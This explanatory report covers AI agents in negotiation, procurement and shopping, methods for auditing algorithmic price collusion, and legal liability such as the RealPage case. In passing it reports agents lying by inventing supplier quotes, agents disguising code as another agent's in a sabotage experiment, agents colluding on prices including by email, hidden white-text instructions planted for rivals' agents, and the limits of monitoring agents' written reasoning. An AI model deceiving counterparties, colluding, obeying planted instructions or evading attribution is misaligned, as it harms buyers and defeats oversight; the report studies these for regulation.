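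With so few people, the survey could easily have missed a mild preference for Opus. The stakes were also low, since the average person took part in about five deals and a weaker agent's worse prices would have cost them around $13 in total. But the employees saw the results of all four runs before answering, whereas someone who gets $38 for a bicycle in an ordinary market never finds out that a better agent would have got $65.

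Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had set higher asking prices. Instructions may matter more when people refine them. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition in which participants repeatedly revised their agents' prompts over about 120,000 negotiations. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), Liang and Xu cite the competition as evidence that prompting strategy is a central influence on results.

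### Automated talks with suppliers

Large retailers use negotiating software mainly for contracts too small to justify a human buyer's time. Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and about 20% of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation, according to Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*. Walmart gave negotiations with such suppliers to a chatbot, which bargains with their human representatives.

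Companies differ in how much they let the software decide. MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* reports that Walmart's system agrees replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval. At the shipping company Maersk, a person approves the final agreement.

The Thunderbird business school case study *Pactum's AI Contract Negotiations* found that pilots at Walmart and Maersk saved money but made it harder to maintain relationships with suppliers. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* reports that suppliers that don't already have the contract often suspect the buyer is using them only to push down the current supplier's price. If these suppliers stop taking part, the buyer loses the competition that made its threat to switch believable.

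Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between buying and selling agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Each pair negotiated a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was. The agents agreed on a contract 98.9% of the time. But with the weakest group of models, 19.2% of negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one side, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. A simple automatic profit check could catch most of these mistakes.

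The stronger model did not always take more of the surplus. It did among OpenAI's models, where replacing a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini cut the buyer's share from 37.9% to 35.2%. But Alibaba's most capable Qwen model kept only 27% when it sold to other companies' top models. Project Deal compared two models from one company, so its results may not predict which model takes more when the models come from different companies.

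The patience that Liang and Xu assigned to each agent accounted for about 90% of the variation in shares that their design could explain. A company can tell its agent to be patient even if delay is expensive. In the experiment, however, each agent knew the other's patience, whereas a real supplier would have to decide whether to believe a buyer who claimed to be in no hurry.

Agents also pay more than they need to. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) tested 18 models that bought stock from simulated suppliers. An agent that accepted every opening quote would have scored 0.50 for negotiation, and the models scored between 0.60 and 0.81. None got prices down to the suppliers' cost floor, and 16 of the 18 tended to pay more when they bought the same item from the same honest supplier again. Some agents get better prices by lying, as Claude Opus 5.5 did when it invented quotes in Vending-Bench.

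### Speed against quality

Buying agents often have to choose among several sellers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), from a project led by Microsoft, simulates this kind of market. Each customer's agent looks for a restaurant or contractor that meets a list of requirements, such as a particular dish and outdoor seating. It searches a directory, questions the businesses' agents, receives priced proposals and pays for one. The larger simulated market had 100 customers and 300 businesses. To the customer, a purchase is worth twice the items' usual price if it meets every requirement, and nothing otherwise.

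When the researchers gave the agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible outcome. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still with longer lists of results. In the restaurant market, going from 3 results to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however long the list was.

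The order of the search results had little effect on the strongest models, but every model strongly favoured the first proposal to arrive. Agents accepted it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

Even the smallest measured advantage from responding first would change what sellers spend money on. With GPT-4.1, the first contractor to respond won 60% of the time and the third won 13.3%. If a job brings in $100 of profit, each request is worth an average of $60 to the first and $13.30 to the third, so a contractor could pay up to $46.70 per request to move from third to first. Lowering its price would help much less, because the customer's agent has often paid someone else before it compares offers.

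Like trading firms racing each other, sellers would pay to be slightly faster than their competitors. Customers could easily end this race by having their agents wait a minute and then compare every proposal, since sellers would then have no reason to respond within a second.

The bias toward the first offer does harm only when a better offer arrives later. Bansal and colleagues suspect that it contributed to the poor results with long lists. Agents that contacted more unsuitable businesses were more likely to receive a bad proposal first.

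Newer models are less influenced by the order of options in a list. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose between New York hotels and then swapped the order. Five small or older models picked the first hotel 88% to 100% of the time, while the other 23, including GPT-5.4, took some account of the hotels' features. The models' choices also differed widely in price. On the same tasks, GPT-5.4 chose rooms averaging $247 a night, while Phi-4 Mini chose rooms averaging $393. Another hotel test, *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), found that being lower on the list reduced a hotel's chance of being recommended by only 2 to 4 percentage points on average, although one older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, favoured the first hotel by about 26 points. However, *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found that AI shoppers strongly preferred the first option.

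In the hotel tests, the agents saw all the options at once. The strongest models in Magentic Marketplace also handled lists well but still accepted the first proposal. Better results with lists therefore don't show that newer agents would wait for a second offer.

### When platforms and sellers exploit the same bias

An online marketplace decides the order in which a shopping agent sees products, and sellers write the descriptions. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, argues that the marketplace and sellers can learn to exploit the agent's biases without communicating with each other. "Vertical" means they are at different levels of the market, unlike competing sellers.

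Affonso simulated a platform, six sellers with products of different quality, and a shopping agent that is a formula, not a language model. Under this formula, a product is more likely to be chosen if it has higher quality or a lower price, but also if it is near the top of the list, has a badge or comes with a persuasive description. Being first instead of fourth makes an otherwise identical product about 3.7 times as likely to be chosen.

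The platform and the sellers use Q-learning. The platform learns how to weigh quality against seller payments when ranking products, and also chooses which products get badges. Sellers learn how much to pay and how strongly to promote their products in the descriptions. Affonso ran 100 trials of 20,000 rounds each and measured consumers' benefit, the quality of the product they get minus its price, in the last 40% of rounds.

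| Who learns | Change in consumers' benefit |
|---|---|
| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Both | −37.1% |

If the two effects simply added up, consumers would lose 17.4%. They lose more than twice that.

The sellers' tactics help consumers as long as the platform ranks by quality. Affonso argues that this is because better sellers can afford to put more into their descriptions, but the model's profit formula includes no cost for descriptions. A more likely reason is that persuasive descriptions work best near the top of the list, where a quality ranking puts the best products. When the platform ranks by payment, a poor product can buy the top position, and its description then helps it sell. The worst seller's share of sales rises from 5.5% to 18.6%.

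The extra harm almost disappears when the agent has no biases, falling from 19.7 percentage points to 0.7. Affonso based the agent's strong preference for the top of the list on tests of 2025 models, and most models in the later hotel tests showed much less of it. The simulation also gives the platform no reason to protect consumers, because the platform earns money only from sellers' payments and the agent buys something in every round, however bad the ranking. A real marketplace that kept recommending poor products would lose customers. The simulation shows how the two kinds of exploitation can reinforce each other, but because of these assumptions its figures probably overstate the harm.

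The arrangement is more stable than a cartel because the platform and the sellers each profit from exploiting the agent whatever the other does, so none of them is tempted to cheat.

### Whether tireless buyers lower prices

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) sets out the case that agents could make markets more competitive. People stop comparing prices when the effort outweighs the likely saving. An agent can request many quotes at once, read every contract and keep negotiating for months. If quotes are spread evenly between $80 and $120, the lowest of three quotes averages $90 and the lowest of nine averages $84. Sellers who expect buyers to search that widely have to charge less. Agents could also help people avoid contracts that profit from their mistakes, such as choosing a phone plan that doesn't match their usage.

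Most agents in Magentic Marketplace, by contrast, contacted few businesses and took the first offer. Patience may not help buyers for long either, because in Rubinstein's model a negotiator gains by being more patient than the other side. If both bicycle traders valued a gain one round later at 99% of the same gain now, whoever made the first offer would get just over half the surplus. Buyers would therefore gain most from patient agents while sellers still negotiated in person.

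Shahidi and colleagues also point out that price differences between sellers largely survived the internet, though many economists expected it to eliminate them. Sellers can make their prices harder to compare or charge each customer a different price. Agents might also weaken competition by matching products to people's tastes too well. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which easier search helps consumers, but search that reveals more about how well each product fits can reduce price competition. If an agent discovers that only one caterer can meet all of a customer's dietary needs, the customer can't bargain by threatening to go elsewhere.

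In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, Huang and Xiao (2026) tested how sellers might respond to these assistants. Language models played the renters, assistants and sellers in 30 simulated car-rental markets, and half the renters had an assistant. Sellers charged avoidable fees, including one for an optional extra, preselected by the sellers, that an assistant could cancel online.

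Assistants saved their users $13.70 a day when sellers couldn't change their terms, and $8.70 when sellers could. Sellers who could change their terms raised the daily rate by $4.40 and reduced the fees. Of the $8.70, $3.70 came from making sure the renter booked a car and didn't have to pay for taxis. Renters without an assistant paid about 40 cents a day more when sellers could change their terms, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

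In this market, buyers kept most of the gain without clearly making others worse off. But the simulated renters read the rental terms on 82.5% of days, while field tracking has found that only 0.1% to 1% of real shoppers open a software licence. Sellers could also defend themselves effectively by accepting cancellations only by phone. Assistants then got the extra cancelled in time in at most 13% of cases, compared with 97% normally.

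Real retailers can also keep agents out. Amazon blocks outside shopping agents such as Meta's Muse, while Walmart admits approved ones within limits that customers set, according to International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026). An agent blocked by Amazon can't play Amazon's offers off against Walmart's, however many quotes it could handle.

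## Finding out which agent acted and whether agents coordinated

A retailer that wants to admit approved shopping agents and block the rest has to know which agent it is dealing with. When something goes wrong, an investigator has to establish which system acted, on whose behalf, and whether it coordinated with others. Each of these takes different evidence. A server log may identify the program that changed a price but not the person who told it to, and knowing both would not show whether the program was colluding with a rival's program.

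### What stock markets record

Securities markets keep the most detailed records. In 2012, two years after the flash crash, the SEC required US exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database of orders for shares and options. Until then, investigators had to combine records from several systems, which was slow and prone to error, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). The exchanges reported in July 2024 that the new system was complete.

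Suppose an investor places an order with a broker, and the broker splits it evenly between two exchanges. The broker and the exchanges report every step, including changes and cancellations, and label each one with an identifier. The database links these identifiers and gives the sequence a single number. Cancellations matter because spoofers place orders they intend to cancel, and an older system that regulators still use covers only completed trades.

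The audit trail collected 154 trillion events in 2024. Its budget for 2026 is about $156 million, nearly three times the annual cost the SEC expected in 2016. A code links each customer's trades across brokers, but since January 2026 the database no longer has to hold names and addresses, so investigators must ask the brokers which customer a code belongs to. In November the SEC proposed to take over the system from the 29 exchanges and associations responsible for it and fund it with money from Congress, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

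The database doesn't cover futures, where the 2010 plunge began. It tracks orders and customers, so it doesn't by itself show which program decided to trade. European Union rules that took effect in 2018 require a firm that trades by algorithm to give each algorithm a code, and the trading venue's records show which algorithm made the investment decision and which one executed the order.

Even that code identifies only the program. A language-model agent's decision also depends on the model version, the instructions and the notes it had at that moment, so an investigator would need the firm's records of all three.

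### Telling agents apart elsewhere

Little of this exists in retail, in procurement or on the open internet. Germany's fuel-price database shows when each petrol station changed its price, but researchers had to guess which stations used pricing software.

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues propose an identifier for each instance, or running copy, of an AI system, which could point to a record of past incidents involving that copy. Their *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes how such an identifier could link an action to the agent's user, its developer and the company that runs it. Agents can start other agents to do part of a job. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), they propose that identifiers could connect these helpers to the original agent, so that someone could stop a harmful agent without shutting down the others.

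Most of the evidence available today is less precise:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internet address | Where a request came from | Which agent sent it |
| Access key or token | Which account sent the request | Which of the account's agents used it |
| Fingerprint of the model | Which model the agent runs on | Which copy of the model acted |
| Instance identifier | Which running copy acted | Whether anyone authorised the action |
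| User's digital signature | What the holder of the user's key approved | Whether the key was in the right hands |

A model's fingerprint is a short code computed from the numbers that make up the trained model. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives an example of two agents from the same release, which therefore have the same fingerprint. If two competing shops rented the same model, the fingerprint would not show which shop's agent had acted.

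Attackers could also use identifiers to target particular agents and the people behind them. Partly to protect privacy, *IDs for AI Systems* proposes attaching the user's identity only where the stakes are high, such as when a company's AI system connects to critical infrastructure. Websites that serve both people and agents can't easily require an identifier, because a visitor without one may be a person.

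An identifier is also only as reliable as the system that checks it. In Anthropic's sabotage experiment, some agents disguised their code as another agent's, so a name in a file would have been weak evidence of who wrote it.

### Who authorised the action

Digital signatures are harder to fake than names. The signer has a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the secret key with a message to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. If someone changes the price in a signed order from $80 to $800, the check fails.

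Payment companies have started to build on this. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, lets a shopper sign either a finished basket or, if the agent will shop alone, a set of limits on what it may buy. With Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced a month later, an agent signs its requests so that a shop can check that Visa has approved the agent. OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol instead gives the agent a payment token that works only for a particular seller and up to a certain amount.

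Signed limits settle only some disputes. Suppose a shopper authorises an agent to buy a television for up to $800, and the agent pays $790 for a model that another shop sells for $600. The signature shows that the agent stayed within its limits, but not why it overpaid or whether the seller's agent misled it.

A signature also proves only that someone with the key approved the message. A thief who copies the key can place orders that look like the owner's until the owner notices and cancels the key. If one department lends its agent's access to another, the borrower's actions appear under the lender's name in the records. Keys that expire quickly and low spending limits reduce the damage, but they don't reveal who used the key. The owner's internal logs might, but the owner has a stake in what they show.

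### Four causes of the same price

Perfect records of who acted would still leave open whether the agents coordinated. In the earlier example where each seller sells 1 − *p* + *r* units and has no costs, the competitive price is 1. Two sellers could both end up charging 1.5 for very different reasons:

| Cause | How both sellers reach 1.5 | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | They agree to charge 1.5 | Messages or a witness |
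| Tacit collusion | Each charges 1 plus a third of the other's price | Each program's responses to other prices |
| Shared model | The same software underestimates how price-sensitive customers are | Software contracts and settings |
| Common cost shock | Each unit now costs 0.5 more to supply | Invoices |

A seller's response to a price cut doesn't always distinguish these cases. Suppose one seller drops its price to 1.20. A rival following the pricing rule in the table will cut its price to 1.40, while a rival that has higher costs and maximises only its current profit will cut further, to 1.35.

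Witnesses can help expose an agreement. The CMA pays up to £250,000 for information about cartels, including algorithmic ones, and now offers leniency to firms that report exchanging sensitive information through a shared algorithm. But if the agents learned to coordinate by themselves, there may be no employee who knows about it.

### The regret audit

Investigators could also test a seller's prices directly. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes auditing whether the seller could have earned more with other prices, given what its rivals charged. A competing seller should have little to gain from changing its prices, but a cartel member could have gained by undercutting the others, so its records should show missed profit.

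The audit takes each price the seller used, looks at all the rounds in which it used that price, and finds the price that would have earned the most in those rounds. The average profit missed per round is the seller's "calibrated regret":

regret = max over σ of (1/*T*) × Σₜ [(σ(*p*ₜ) − *c*) × *x*ₜ(σ(*p*ₜ)) − (*p*ₜ − *c*) × *x*ₜ(*p*ₜ)]

Here *T* is the number of rounds, *p*ₜ the price in round *t*, *c* the cost per unit, and *x*ₜ(*p*) the number of units the seller would have sold at price *p* in that round. The rule σ replaces each price with another or leaves it unchanged.

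Take a seller whose units cost $4 and who can charge $6, $8 or $10:

| Round | Price charged | Sales at $6 | Sales at $8 | Sales at $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | 22 | 18 | 10 |
| 2 | $10 | 20 | 16 | 10 |
| 3 | $6 | 20 | 4 | 0 |

The seller earned $60, $60 and $40, or $160 in total. Charging $8 in the first two rounds would have brought in $72 and $64, which is $16 more than the seller earned in those rounds. In the third round, $6 was already the best price. The regret is therefore $16 ÷ 3, or about $5.33 a round.

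A simpler audit would compare the seller's profit with what it could have earned by charging one price throughout. The seller would pass, because the best single price, $8, would have earned only $152. It fails the stricter version because it evidently knew that demand was weak in the third round. As *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains, a seller that varies its price reveals that it has some information, and the audit checks whether the seller made full use of that information.

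*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows another weakness of the simpler audit. It constructs a market in which one seller steers another's learning algorithm towards high prices. Neither seller has any private information, yet both pass the audit while earning more than competing sellers would.

In the example where both sellers charge 1.5, the stricter audit can distinguish higher costs from the other three causes. If the sellers have no costs, either could have earned about 4% more by charging 1.25 while the other stayed at 1.5. If costs have risen by 0.5, neither could have earned more by changing its price, so the regret is zero.

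The audit can also catch collusion that involves no threats. In the earlier example from Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, the shop that sets random prices earns about $37 a round, but it could have earned nearly $100 by always charging slightly less than its rival, whose algorithm settles on a price just under $100. The rival would pass the audit because it is already charging the most profitable price it can.

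### How much data the audit needs

A real seller knows what it sold at the price it charged, but not what it would have sold at other prices. Hartline and colleagues therefore require the pricing algorithm to occasionally try every price at random and to record the probability of each. If the algorithm charges $8 with a probability of 10% and sells 18 units, the auditor divides the 18 units by 10% and counts 180. When the algorithm charges another price, the auditor counts sales at $8 as zero. Each of these figures is far off, but their average over many rounds is close to the true number.

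With three possible prices, each tried at least 10% of the time, Hartline and colleagues' formula requires about 5.1 million rounds to estimate regret with 95% confidence and a margin of error of 5% of the highest price. A shop that reprices hourly would need almost 600 years to complete that many. The formula allows for the worst case. A busy website that draws a new price for each customer could collect the data much faster, but a small shop probably couldn't.

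The 2025 refinement drops the requirement that a seller try every price, since a seller may have harmless reasons to charge $2.99 and never $3.00. Where data are missing, the auditor assumes the outcome that looks worst for the seller. A larger number of honest sellers can then take the audit, but a seller that has tried few prices may still fail it.

### What the audit misses

The auditor needs to know roughly what the seller's costs are. In the three-round example, a seller whose units cost $5.20 would have had no better prices to choose, so its regret would be zero. An auditor who knows only that the cost is between $4 and $6 has to pass the seller, because the cost could be $5.20. In simulations by Hartline and colleagues, Q-learning sellers that charged high prices appeared to have high regret when the auditor had a narrow and accurate range for their costs, and low regret when the range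 went far above the true cost. The audit also can't detect a seller that ignores information that would have led it to charge less.

High regret doesn't prove collusion either. An agent that overcharges because it has learned badly will fail the test, as the GPT sellers in Lee's markets probably would have. Hartline and colleagues accept this, arguing that good pricing algorithms can pass the test whatever their rivals do, so a regulator could reasonably require every seller to use one.

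A seller that anticipates its rival's reaction can also fail the audit. In Brown and MacKay's example, the slow seller charges 1.5 and its faster rival charges 1.25. With the rival's price fixed at 1.25, the slow seller would have earned about 13% more by charging 1.125. The audit would count this as regret, although the slow seller would have earned less in practice because the rival would have cut its price too. Economists still dispute whether high prices that depend on rivals' reactions are collusive. Many would call the slow seller's choice ordinary foresight, but Hartline and colleagues regard such prices as collusive, and their audit relies on that view.

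### Questioning the program

A price history shows what a pricing program did in the situations it encountered, but not what it would have done in others. In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) propose that an auditor stop the sellers' programs from learning and test how each would respond to every possible set of prices. The auditor can then draw a graph with an arrow from each set of prices to the one that would follow it.

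Two sellers with three possible prices can produce nine price combinations. In a simple competitive market, all nine lead straight to the low price. In a typical collusive market, seven lead first to a round of low prices, as punishment, and then back to the high price. The auditor can look for this kind of bottleneck without knowing costs or demand.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn tested the method on 1,800 pairs of Q-learning algorithms. The profit-gain index tended to be higher when more situations passed through a single bottleneck. Their three main measures correlated with the index at between 0.57 and 0.67 in absolute value, which is strong enough to help choose whom to investigate but too weak to establish guilt. A bottleneck also may not be a punishment, since the algorithms that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested often cut their prices even after a rival had raised its own.

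Language-model agents would be harder to map because their responses depend on written notes as well as prices, and nobody can list every note an agent might write.

### Whether written reasoning reveals collusion

Language models can write out their reasoning before choosing a price, which leaves evidence that Q-learning doesn't. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested how well this reasoning matches what the agents do. They used nine models in the two-seller market from the earlier experiments and eight of them in a three-seller version, with 300 rounds per run.

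Lee and Park measured two kinds of faithfulness. Structural faithfulness is the degree to which the factors an agent mentions match those that seem to drive its prices. In the two-seller market, they had another language model list every cause and effect the agent mentioned, such as "my rival's price affects my sales", and then checked statistically whether past changes in one quantity helped to predict another. A score of 1 means that the links the agent mentioned match the links found statistically.

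Intent faithfulness is whether an agent that sounds cooperative or competitive also prices that way. Lee and Park classified the reasoning in each round as cooperative, competitive or neutral by its wording, and the price by whether it was above, below or close to the rival's last price. An intent gap of 0 means that each category was as common in the agent's reasoning as in its prices.

| Model (two sellers) | Profit-gain index | Structural faithfulness | Intent gap |
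|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.89 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

Structural faithfulness scores didn't distinguish the agents that kept prices high from those that didn't. Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned almost as much as a perfect cartel and had one of the lowest scores, while GPT-5 also kept prices high and had the highest score. With three sellers, the three commercial models (GPT-5 and the two Claude models) earned less, but still more than competing sellers would, and the scores were again a poor guide to which agents kept prices high.

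Lee and Park conclude that monitoring agents' reasoning can't be the only safeguard against collusion. That seems right, but their experiment doesn't show that such monitoring is useless, because they measured whether the reasoning was accurate, not whether a reader could spot collusion in it. The two Claude models had the smallest intent gaps, and Lee and Park accept that a regulator could have recognised the coordination from what these models wrote. But a monitor that searches only for dishonesty wouldn't flag an honest account of cooperative pricing.

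Both measures also work poorly when prices are stable. In a typical three-seller run, Sonnet settled near the monopoly price within 20 rounds and stayed there. If a price hardly moves, statistics can't show what influences it, so Sonnet's low structural score may partly reflect steady prices rather than misleading reasoning. Two sellers that hold the same high price count as neutral, not cooperative, on the intent measure.

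Lee and Park suggest adding tests of actual prices and asking agents what they would do if a competitor charged a different price. The second idea resembles Eschenbaum and Meylahn's audit, but it requires the investigator to recreate the agent as it was. The company would have to keep the agent's instructions and notes, and the developer would have to keep the old model available.

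## Who is legally responsible

Even a complete record of what an agent did may not make anyone liable for high prices, because cartel law mostly punishes agreements.

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits any "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" that restrains trade. Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and also "concerted practices", in which rivals knowingly cooperate instead of competing, without reaching an agreement. A company does not break either law merely by watching a rival's prices and setting its own accordingly. The EU's Court of Justice held in 1975 that companies may adapt intelligently to their competitors' behaviour. US courts likewise require evidence beyond similar prices, such as secret meetings or price rises that would make no sense for a firm acting alone.

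Competition law prohibits rivals from agreeing to keep prices high, but generally allows them to respond independently to each other's prices. A practical reason is that a judge can order two petrol stations to stop phoning each other, but can't sensibly order one to ignore the price across the road. The rule costs buyers little if rivals rarely manage to keep prices high without talking. It could cost them more if AI agents do this easily, as language models have in simulated markets.

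### Four situations

The legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke described four ways software could help rivals collude, and the CMA used their list in its March 2026 statement on AI.

| Situation | Main cases | Is there an agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Software carries out a human cartel | Topkins | Yes |
| Rivals use the same supplier or data hub | Eturas, RealPage | Depends on what they knew and shared |
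| Each firm's own software reacts predictably to rivals | No leading case | Usually not |
| Agents teach themselves to coordinate | No leading case | Probably not, unless they communicate |

David Topkins, an executive at an online poster seller, agreed with competitors in 2013 to fix the prices of certain posters on Amazon's US marketplace. He then wrote code that made his company's pricing software follow the agreement. He pleaded guilty in 2015 and agreed to pay a $20,000 fine. Using software to set the prices was not a defence, because people had made the agreement.

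Eturas ran a booking system for Lithuanian travel agencies. In 2009 it sent them a message through the system announcing a 3% cap on online discounts, and changed the software to apply it. Agencies could still offer bigger discounts, but only by taking extra steps. In 2016 the Court of Justice ruled that an agency that knew about the message could count as part of a concerted practice, unless it had publicly objected, reported the message to the authorities or otherwise shown that it wasn't taking part. But sending the message did not prove that every agency had read it. The ruling leaves open whether a company counts as knowing about a message that only its AI agent has read.

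Sharing a supplier is not illegal in itself. In August 2025 a US appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed the same pricing software (*Gibson v. Cendyn*). The claim on appeal did not depend on the software pooling the hotels' confidential data.

### The RealPage case

RealPage is the largest US supplier of software that recommends apartment rents. The federal government and several states sued it in August 2024 and added six landlords to the case in January 2025. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage's software to price about a third of the one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, according to WSOC-TV.

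The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes two kinds of alleged agreement. In one, landlords agreed to give RealPage confidential data, such as new leases and expected occupancy, for use in pricing their competitors' apartments. In the other, they agreed to align their prices by using the software as RealPage had designed it, which they could do without speaking to each other. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) in its case against the landlord Willow Bridge argues that each landlord had an agreement with RealPage and understood that the software was likely to align prices.

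The federal settlement with RealPage sets these main terms:

- The software may not use competing landlords' confidential data when it recommends a rent. A building with too little history of its own may borrow data from another metropolitan area.
- RealPage may train its models only on confidential data that are at least 12 months old and don't come from current leases.
- Its existing models may not estimate differences between areas smaller than a state.
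- Any limit on price changes must be the same for increases and decreases, and each landlord must choose the limit itself.
- Landlords must be free to reject a recommended rent.
- A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months.

RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing in its antitrust settlement with the Department of Justice (Rico, 2025). A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). It runs for seven years but could end after four, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

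The states' antitrust case against RealPage continues after a court refused to dismiss it around the start of October, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026). Two landlords, Greystar and LivCor, have settled with the states, and Willow Bridge settled with the federal government in July. Law360's *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal Talks* reports that the parties in a separate group of cases in Tennessee were negotiating a settlement in October.

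None of this resolves whether adopting shared software amounts to an agreement between its users. The settlement deals mainly with confidential data, so similar terms would do little to stop agents from coordinating by reading public prices.

### New laws and guidance

California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to a "common pricing algorithm", meaning one with at least two users that uses competitor data. Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) notes that the law does not expressly exempt public data. Two shops that rented the same language model and let it read each other's prices might therefore be using a common pricing algorithm.

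That would not be enough to make them liable. The first prohibition covers using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, which was already illegal. The second covers coercing someone to adopt the algorithm's recommendations. The law doesn't define coercion, though a legislative committee described it as imposing negative consequences on those who refuse. Lawmakers dropped a provision in an earlier version of the bill that would have banned algorithms that use competitors' nonpublic data, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025).

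AB 325 may matter more for how it changes the start of a lawsuit. Someone suing under California's antitrust law now only has to make a plausible claim, and doesn't have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. Plaintiffs usually get access to a company's internal records only if the case survives this stage, and those records may hold the only evidence of an agent's instructions. Cleary Gottlieb is unsure how far the new standard differs from the federal one. A companion law raised the maximum criminal fine for a company from $1 million to $6 million, or twice the gain or loss if that is more.

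New York went further in December 2025, when it became the first state to ban pricing algorithms for setting residential rents, according to Multifamily Dive (2026). The law made it illegal for landlords to set rents based on recommendations from software that performs a "coordinating function". A federal judge temporarily blocked that provision on 29 September 2026, according to Devlin's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* (2026). The judge treated the recommendations as commercial speech, which the US constitution partly protects, and called the decision a "close call". The state asked the judge to reconsider, and RealPage has opposed the request, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*.

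The ruling may not protect fully autonomous agents. An agent that sets the rent itself doesn't recommend anything to a landlord, and US courts usually treat charging a price as conduct, not speech.

In the UK, predictable or self-taught coordination would also be banned only if it involved an agreement or concerted practice. But in a market investigation, the CMA can order changes to a market where firms coordinate, even if it hasn't established that they reached an understanding. This probably makes the UK better equipped than the US to deal with agents that collude tacitly, although an investigation takes a long time and doesn't punish anyone for past prices.

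The CMA also advises companies to test how different prompts affect their pricing agents and to consider instructing them not to collude. It warns that pricing consultants can be liable too, for example if they base recommendations to one client on a rival's confidential information.

Under the European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which compare an algorithm to an employee, "an algorithm remains under the firm's control, and therefore the firm is liable" (quoted in Prompers, Ford and colleagues, *Agentic AI*). This makes the firm responsible for an illegal pricing practice, but it doesn't make tacit collusion illegal. The EU's AI Act doesn't fill the gap either, since its list of high-risk uses covers pricing only for life and health insurance.

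The comparison with an employee matters most when agents communicate with each other. In Vending-Bench Arena, agents agreed on prices by email. If two European shops' agents did the same, the shops would probably be liable even if nobody had told the agents to collude. US law is less clear. The Supreme Court has described an illegal agreement as a "conscious commitment to a common scheme", and it is uncertain whether an agent can make such a commitment for a company whose staff know nothing about it.

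Agents could also communicate in ways people don't notice. Prompers and colleagues describe how competitors could hide instructions in published material, such as white text on a white background, for each other's agents to raise prices on a certain date. If several firms knowingly did this, it would look much like an ordinary cartel. A single firm that hid instructions to favour its own products would not be colluding, but if it held a dominant position, it might be abusing it.

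### Three proposals for the gap

The economist Joseph Harrington argued in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018) that the law should ban certain pricing rules. Courts look for communication between people partly because they can't see the strategy in a manager's head. A program's strategy is in its code, so an investigator can read the code or test how the program responds to different prices. Harrington would prohibit rules that reward rivals for keeping prices high and punish them for cutting prices. For example, a program might charge 1.92 until a rival undercuts it, then charge 1.47 for ten rounds before returning to 1.92. To decide what else to ban, researchers would simulate many markets and look for features common in programs that collude and rare in those that compete.

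Punishing a rival for cutting prices can look like ordinary competition. A shop that matches every price cut may be fighting for customers or discouraging rivals from cutting, and a ban that covered both would stop some prices from falling. A ban on punishment alone would miss cases like the one Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found, in which prices stay high without threats. Language-model agents are also harder to investigate because their pricing strategy isn't written in code that an investigator can read.

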